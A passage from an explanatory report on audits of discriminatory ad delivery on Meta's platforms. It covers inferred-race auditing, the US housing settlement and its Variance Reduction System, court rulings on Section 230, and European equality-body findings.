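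Differences in users' interest are a bigger problem here than they were for the job ads. Black users may be more likely to know someone who attended Strayer, or to recognise its name. The researchers acknowledge family ties to a college and familiarity with its brand as possible confounders, and say that choosing non-elite colleges and random voters keeps their influence small. Some influence seems likely to remain, because one student body is 79% Black and the other 7%. The reach trials for job ads separated the platform's part in the skew from the advertiser's, but the study cannot do that here because all these ads used website traffic as their objective.

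The researchers answer that a disparate impact claim concerns the outcome, and that the platform would then have to justify the cause. Their study became part of a legal challenge to Meta, described in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights' *New lawsuit challenges big tech firm Meta for discrimination in advertising*.

### When auditors have to guess race

All these racial audits depended on voter records that list race, which only a few US states publish. Elsewhere, an auditor would have to infer race. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses a person's surname and where they live to estimate the probability that they belong to a racial group. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) worked out how BISG's errors affect an audit with paired ads.

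They prove that, under their assumptions, such mistakes do not create a skew where none exists, but do shrink a real one. Suppose a platform shows a neutral ad equally to Black and white users, and shows a job ad to 8% of the Black users and 12% of the white users in an evenly split audience. Black users then make up 50% of the neutral ad's viewers and 40% of the job ad's, a gap of 10 points. Now suppose 40% of the people the auditor labels Black are really white, and 10% of those labelled white are really Black. The job ad reaches 9.6% of the people labelled Black and 11.6% of those labelled white, so its audience appears to be about 45% Black, and the measured gap is less than half the real one.

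Errors this large are realistic. The researchers applied BISG to a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters and labelled people Black or white if the estimated probability of that race was above 50%. About 47% of the people labelled Black were actually white. In simulated audits with about 650 views per ad, an auditor who ignored the errors would have missed true gaps of roughly 4 to 13 points that an auditor who knew everyone's race would have detected.

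Their correction measures the error rates on voters whose race is known, uses the ad's overall delivery figures to estimate how those errors carried over to its viewers, and adjusts the counts before testing for skew. It recovered the hidden gaps in simulation, but the researchers have not tried it on real ads. It assumes that the platform's skew follows people's true race. It also assumes that the second ad in the pair is neutral, which would be false if both ads were skewed. Because it treats the error rates as known exactly, it can make a result look more certain than it is.

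The 2021 LinkedIn trials may have had a similar problem with gender. The researchers uploaded only first and last names, and about 12% of the names matched an account. A James Smith from a county that supplied men could have matched a James Smith in a county that supplied women, and the audit would then have counted him as a woman. Such errors would have made the two ads' audiences look more alike than they were.

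## How have regulators and courts used this evidence?

The US government first acted over Facebook's ad delivery on 28 March 2019, six days before Ali and colleagues published their study, when the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged the company with housing discrimination. In its *Charge of Discrimination*, HUD distinguished delivery from targeting. It alleged that Facebook considers sex, and close proxies for other protected characteristics, when it decides which eligible users see an ad, so an advertiser that wants a broad audience may be unable to get one.

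HUD also objected to pricing. It quoted a help page where Facebook told advertisers that the system would spend more of their budget on men if men were cheaper to reach. This is how competition among advertisers can skew delivery, an effect the 2019 budget experiment later measured.

The charge cites Facebook's own web pages and no studies. Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer in several suits against Facebook, told ProPublica that his side had already been making the same argument about delivery for nearly a year in an age discrimination case. The charge was therefore separate from the 2019 study. The study's publication cannot have prompted the charge, but it did provide public evidence soon after Facebook said there was none.

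### The Justice Department's complaint

Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the charge, which sent the case to the Justice Department. The two sides postponed the deadline for a lawsuit while they negotiated. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022), filed on 21 June, challenges three practices: offering advertisers protected traits as targeting options, building audiences that resemble an advertiser's customers, and how Facebook delivers ads.

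The department alleges that Facebook's ad delivery involves both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The disparate treatment claim is that Facebook deliberately gave its algorithms data that revealed users' protected characteristics and failed to stop the algorithms from relying on it. According to the complaint, Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that race and sex were among the variables. The department adds that the algorithms learned from clicks made before 2019, while advertisers could still exclude protected groups from housing ads, and so would underestimate those groups' interest. The disparate impact claim is that delivery steers housing ads by race without adequate justification, regardless of Facebook's intent.

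The complaint's evidence on lookalike audiences comes from an unnamed academic paper dated December 2019. The date and figures match those of *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019). Three of its five authors also worked on Ali et al. (2019).

Researchers compared Special Ad Audiences, the rebuilt tool that the March 2019 settlement required, with the original Lookalike Audiences. They uploaded lists of 10,000 New York voters with a known share of men, used both tools to find similar people, and showed each resulting audience the same ad for Google's search engine. When the list contained only men, the Lookalike audience was over 99% male and the Special Ad audience was over 95% male. Removing the gender field made little difference because other data about users can reveal so much about their gender.

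In another test, the researchers acted as an employer looking for people like its current staff. They built one Special Ad Audience from the email addresses of Facebook employees and another from random phone numbers. Men made up 88% of the people a job ad reached in the first audience and 54% of those the same ad reached in the second.

The department goes further than Sapiezynski and colleagues. Its complaint alleges that the new tool built audiences partly "based" on sex, while the researchers say they do not believe Facebook built the tool incorrectly or broke the settlement. Their results fit a claim of disparate impact better than one of intentional discrimination. To support a claim of intentional discrimination, the department alleges that Facebook employees recognised in 2018 that removing protected characteristics from the inputs would not be enough.

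The complaint also mentions unnamed researchers who found that housing ads picturing a Black family were less likely to reach white users than otherwise identical ads picturing a white family. This may refer to the first version of the 2019 delivery study, which included such ads that the researchers later dropped, but the complaint gives too little detail to be sure.

For delivery, the department relied more heavily on its own tests. It took real, randomly selected ads for houses in two neighbouring towns in New York State, one more than 60% Black and the other more than 90% white. It then placed more than 150 ads, aimed at equal numbers of Black and white people who lived near the towns and were similar in income, age and sex. Facebook delivered the ads more than 80,000 times, and the ads for each town went disproportionately to users of that town's majority race. Further tests indicated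 that users' expressed interest in living in one town or the other did not explain the difference.

These tests follow much the same logic as the academic audits. Matching people by income also addresses an obvious defence, that Facebook was showing houses to people who could afford them. But the complaint describes the steering only as "substantial" and gives no figure for its size. The parties filed their settlement on the same day as the complaint, so no court weighed the evidence.

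### What the settlement measured

In its *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with the U.S. Department of Justice, Meta denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. Meta earned about that much from advertising every half minute in 2021. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to develop the VRS.

The VRS compares two sets of percentages. One is the share of an ad's impressions (the number of times it appears) that goes to each group. The other is each group's share of the eligible audience, weighted by how many ads of any kind each person has seen on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Someone who saw 300 ads counts three times as much as someone who saw 100, so the baseline takes account of how much people use the platforms. The settlement's "variance", which is not the statistical quantity of that name, is half the sum of the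 differences:

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose the weighted eligible audience for a housing ad is 50% white, 20% Black, 20% Hispanic and 10% other, and the ad's impressions are 56%, 15%, 18% and 11% for the same groups. The differences are 6, 5, 2 and 1 points, and the variance is half their sum, or 7%. This means 7% of the impressions would have to go to different groups to match the baseline. Meta takes sex from users' profiles but estimates race with a version of BISG.

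The parties later agreed on the share of housing ads that must stay within each limit:

| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Variance compares an ad's audience with the weighted eligible audience, so the 10% limit can allow a gap that a comparison of paired ads would reveal. If women make up half of the weighted eligible audience, an ad with 42% of its impressions going to women and another with 58% both have a variance of 8%. Both meet the limit, but an auditor who ran them as a pair would find a gap of 16 percentage points. The limit is also loose for small groups. If Black users make up 10% of the baseline, an ad that reaches none of them can still meet the limit, with a variance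 of exactly 10%.

The VRS is meant to correct an ad audience's departure from the baseline even if competition from other advertisers caused it, so it does not need to establish why the audience is uneven.

The consulting firm Guidehouse checks Meta's compliance every four months. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports from 2023 and 2024. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies. It does not run its own test ads, so it has little way to check those totals.

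The U.S. Department of Justice said in January 2023 that court oversight would last through 27 June 2026, the end of the settlement's four-year term. Unless the parties extended it, Meta's obligation to run the VRS ended then, though the company could keep the system voluntarily. The settlement permanently released the housing claims the government had as of June 2022, but it barred new federal lawsuits over the same practices only during the term.

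### An outside test of the VRS

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, by Imana, Korolova and two colleagues, tested the VRS by comparing copies of the same ad with and without it. The researchers could not switch the system off for real housing ads without breaking Meta's rules, so they ran ads for other things, such as golf, hair products and universities, and declared one copy of each as a housing ad to activate the VRS. They showed the two copies to separate but similar audiences so that the ads would not compete with each other. They made 36 comparisons, half by race and half by gender.

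Racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons without the VRS, but fell below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15 when the VRS was used. Gender variance was below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons even without the VRS, so there was less to correct.

The researchers did not know Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average delivery of their own VRS ads, which may make those ads look closer to the baseline than they were. Still, with the VRS on, ads for very different things reached audiences with similar racial mixes, which is good evidence that the system works as intended.

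On average, however, an ad with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per person reached. For the hair product, both groups lost exposure in four of six comparisons. The settlement permits this "levelling down", because an ad can meet its targets by reaching fewer people from the favoured group without reaching more from the other.

The compliance metric also counts impressions rather than people. If the baseline were half men and half women, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The metric also gives every ad above the minimum size equal weight, although a few large ads can account for most of what users see. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% received 78.9% of the impressions. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving the largest ads, and therefore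 most impressions, uncorrected. The researchers present this as a loophole but do not show that Meta uses it.

Meta says it has extended the VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement does not cover. The researchers tested this by running copies of the hair product ad declared as housing, job or credit ads. The people shown the ad were about 43–44% Black when it was declared as a housing ad and 55–60% Black when it was declared as a job or credit ad, close to the 60–65% without the VRS. The test used only one ad, repeated on three audiences, but it suggests that the VRS reduces skew much less for job ads, the kind the 2021 audit examined.

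Variance can be reduced without reaching fewer people. The researchers also divided a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most comparisons, the four campaigns reached more people in each group than a single $20 campaign with the VRS. Advertisers often lack the data to split their budgets this way, but the researchers argue that Meta could do it using the demographic estimates that the VRS uses.

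### Does Section 230 protect delivery?

The federal settlement left this question open. Facebook had argued in earlier litigation that advertisers were "wholly responsible" for where, how and when their ads appeared. Ali and colleagues called that misleading, because their experiments showed that Facebook chose who saw an ad even when the advertiser targeted everyone alike. Courts often ask whether a platform "materially contributes" to the alleged illegality. If uneven delivery is itself illegal, the platform contributes to it through its own conduct, even if the ad's text and picture are lawful.

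A California appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023). Samantha Liapes alleged that Facebook's targeting tools and delivery algorithm had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and gender. The court allowed her to sue under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, a state law against discrimination by businesses. It reasoned that Facebook had materially contributed to the alleged illegality by designing the tools. The court considered only her allegations and did not decide whether audits or other evidence proved them. Critics such as Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objected that the court's reasoning could threaten much ordinary advertising aimed at a particular age group or gender.

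A case in Washington, DC, is more closely connected to the audits. The Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads toward Black users, the pattern Imana and colleagues found in their education-ad audit. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, written by a former employee of the organisation leading the lawsuit, explicitly links the case to that audit.

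In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia refused to dismiss the case (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*). The center claims that Meta denies Black users equal enjoyment of a service, personalised advertising, in violation of the District's human rights and consumer protection laws. It also claims that Meta misleads users by saying it selects ads for their relevance when it partly selects them by race. Williams found both claims plausible enough to proceed, and held that the center had connected a specific practice, the delivery algorithm, to a racial disparity.

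On Section 230, Williams asked where the alleged harm originated. The statute would protect Meta if the harm came from the content of the colleges' ads, but the center complained about Meta's choice of who saw them. Williams held that Meta was not immune merely because that choice depended on there being ads to deliver. In *Liapes*, the court instead asked whether Facebook had helped to make the content unlawful. Williams's reasoning is closer to the audits' design, which separates the platform's choice from the advertiser's.

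The order does not cite any audit. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Meta can still dispute the evidence, including whether differences in users' interest explain the disparity. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* as ongoing in September 2025.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

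State and local law matter more now because the federal government has turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In September 2025 HUD withdrew its 2024 guidance on how the Fair Housing Act applies to digital advertising, including delivery by algorithms. That guidance had advised platforms to test their systems for discriminatory outcomes.

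The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still bring them. The government can still allege disparate treatment, as it did in 2022, but such claims generally require evidence of intent, which an outside audit of delivery cannot easily provide.

HUD had considered a narrower retreat in August 2019, during Trump's first term and five months after charging Facebook. It proposed a defence for companies whose algorithms did not rely on protected characteristics or close substitutes for them. Sapiezynski and colleagues argued that this was a mistake because they had found that Special Ad Audiences remained skewed after Facebook removed protected characteristics from the inputs.

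### Tests and findings in Europe

European equality bodies have gone further than US courts by finding that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated. Their evidence came mainly from Global Witness, a London campaign group, rather than from the American audits. In a 2021 test in Britain, the group found that 96% of those shown an ad for mechanics were men and 95% of those shown an ad for nursery nurses were women. It later ran tests in other countries and worked with women's rights organisations to bring complaints.

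Like the 2019 study, these tests do not rule out differences in qualifications, although the gaps are very large.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded in February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users, but did not find age discrimination. In October 2025 France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, found that Facebook's system discriminated indirectly by sex. Indirect discrimination is European law's counterpart to disparate impact. Neither body's findings are legally binding, so the complainants would need a court or another regulator to force Meta to change its system.
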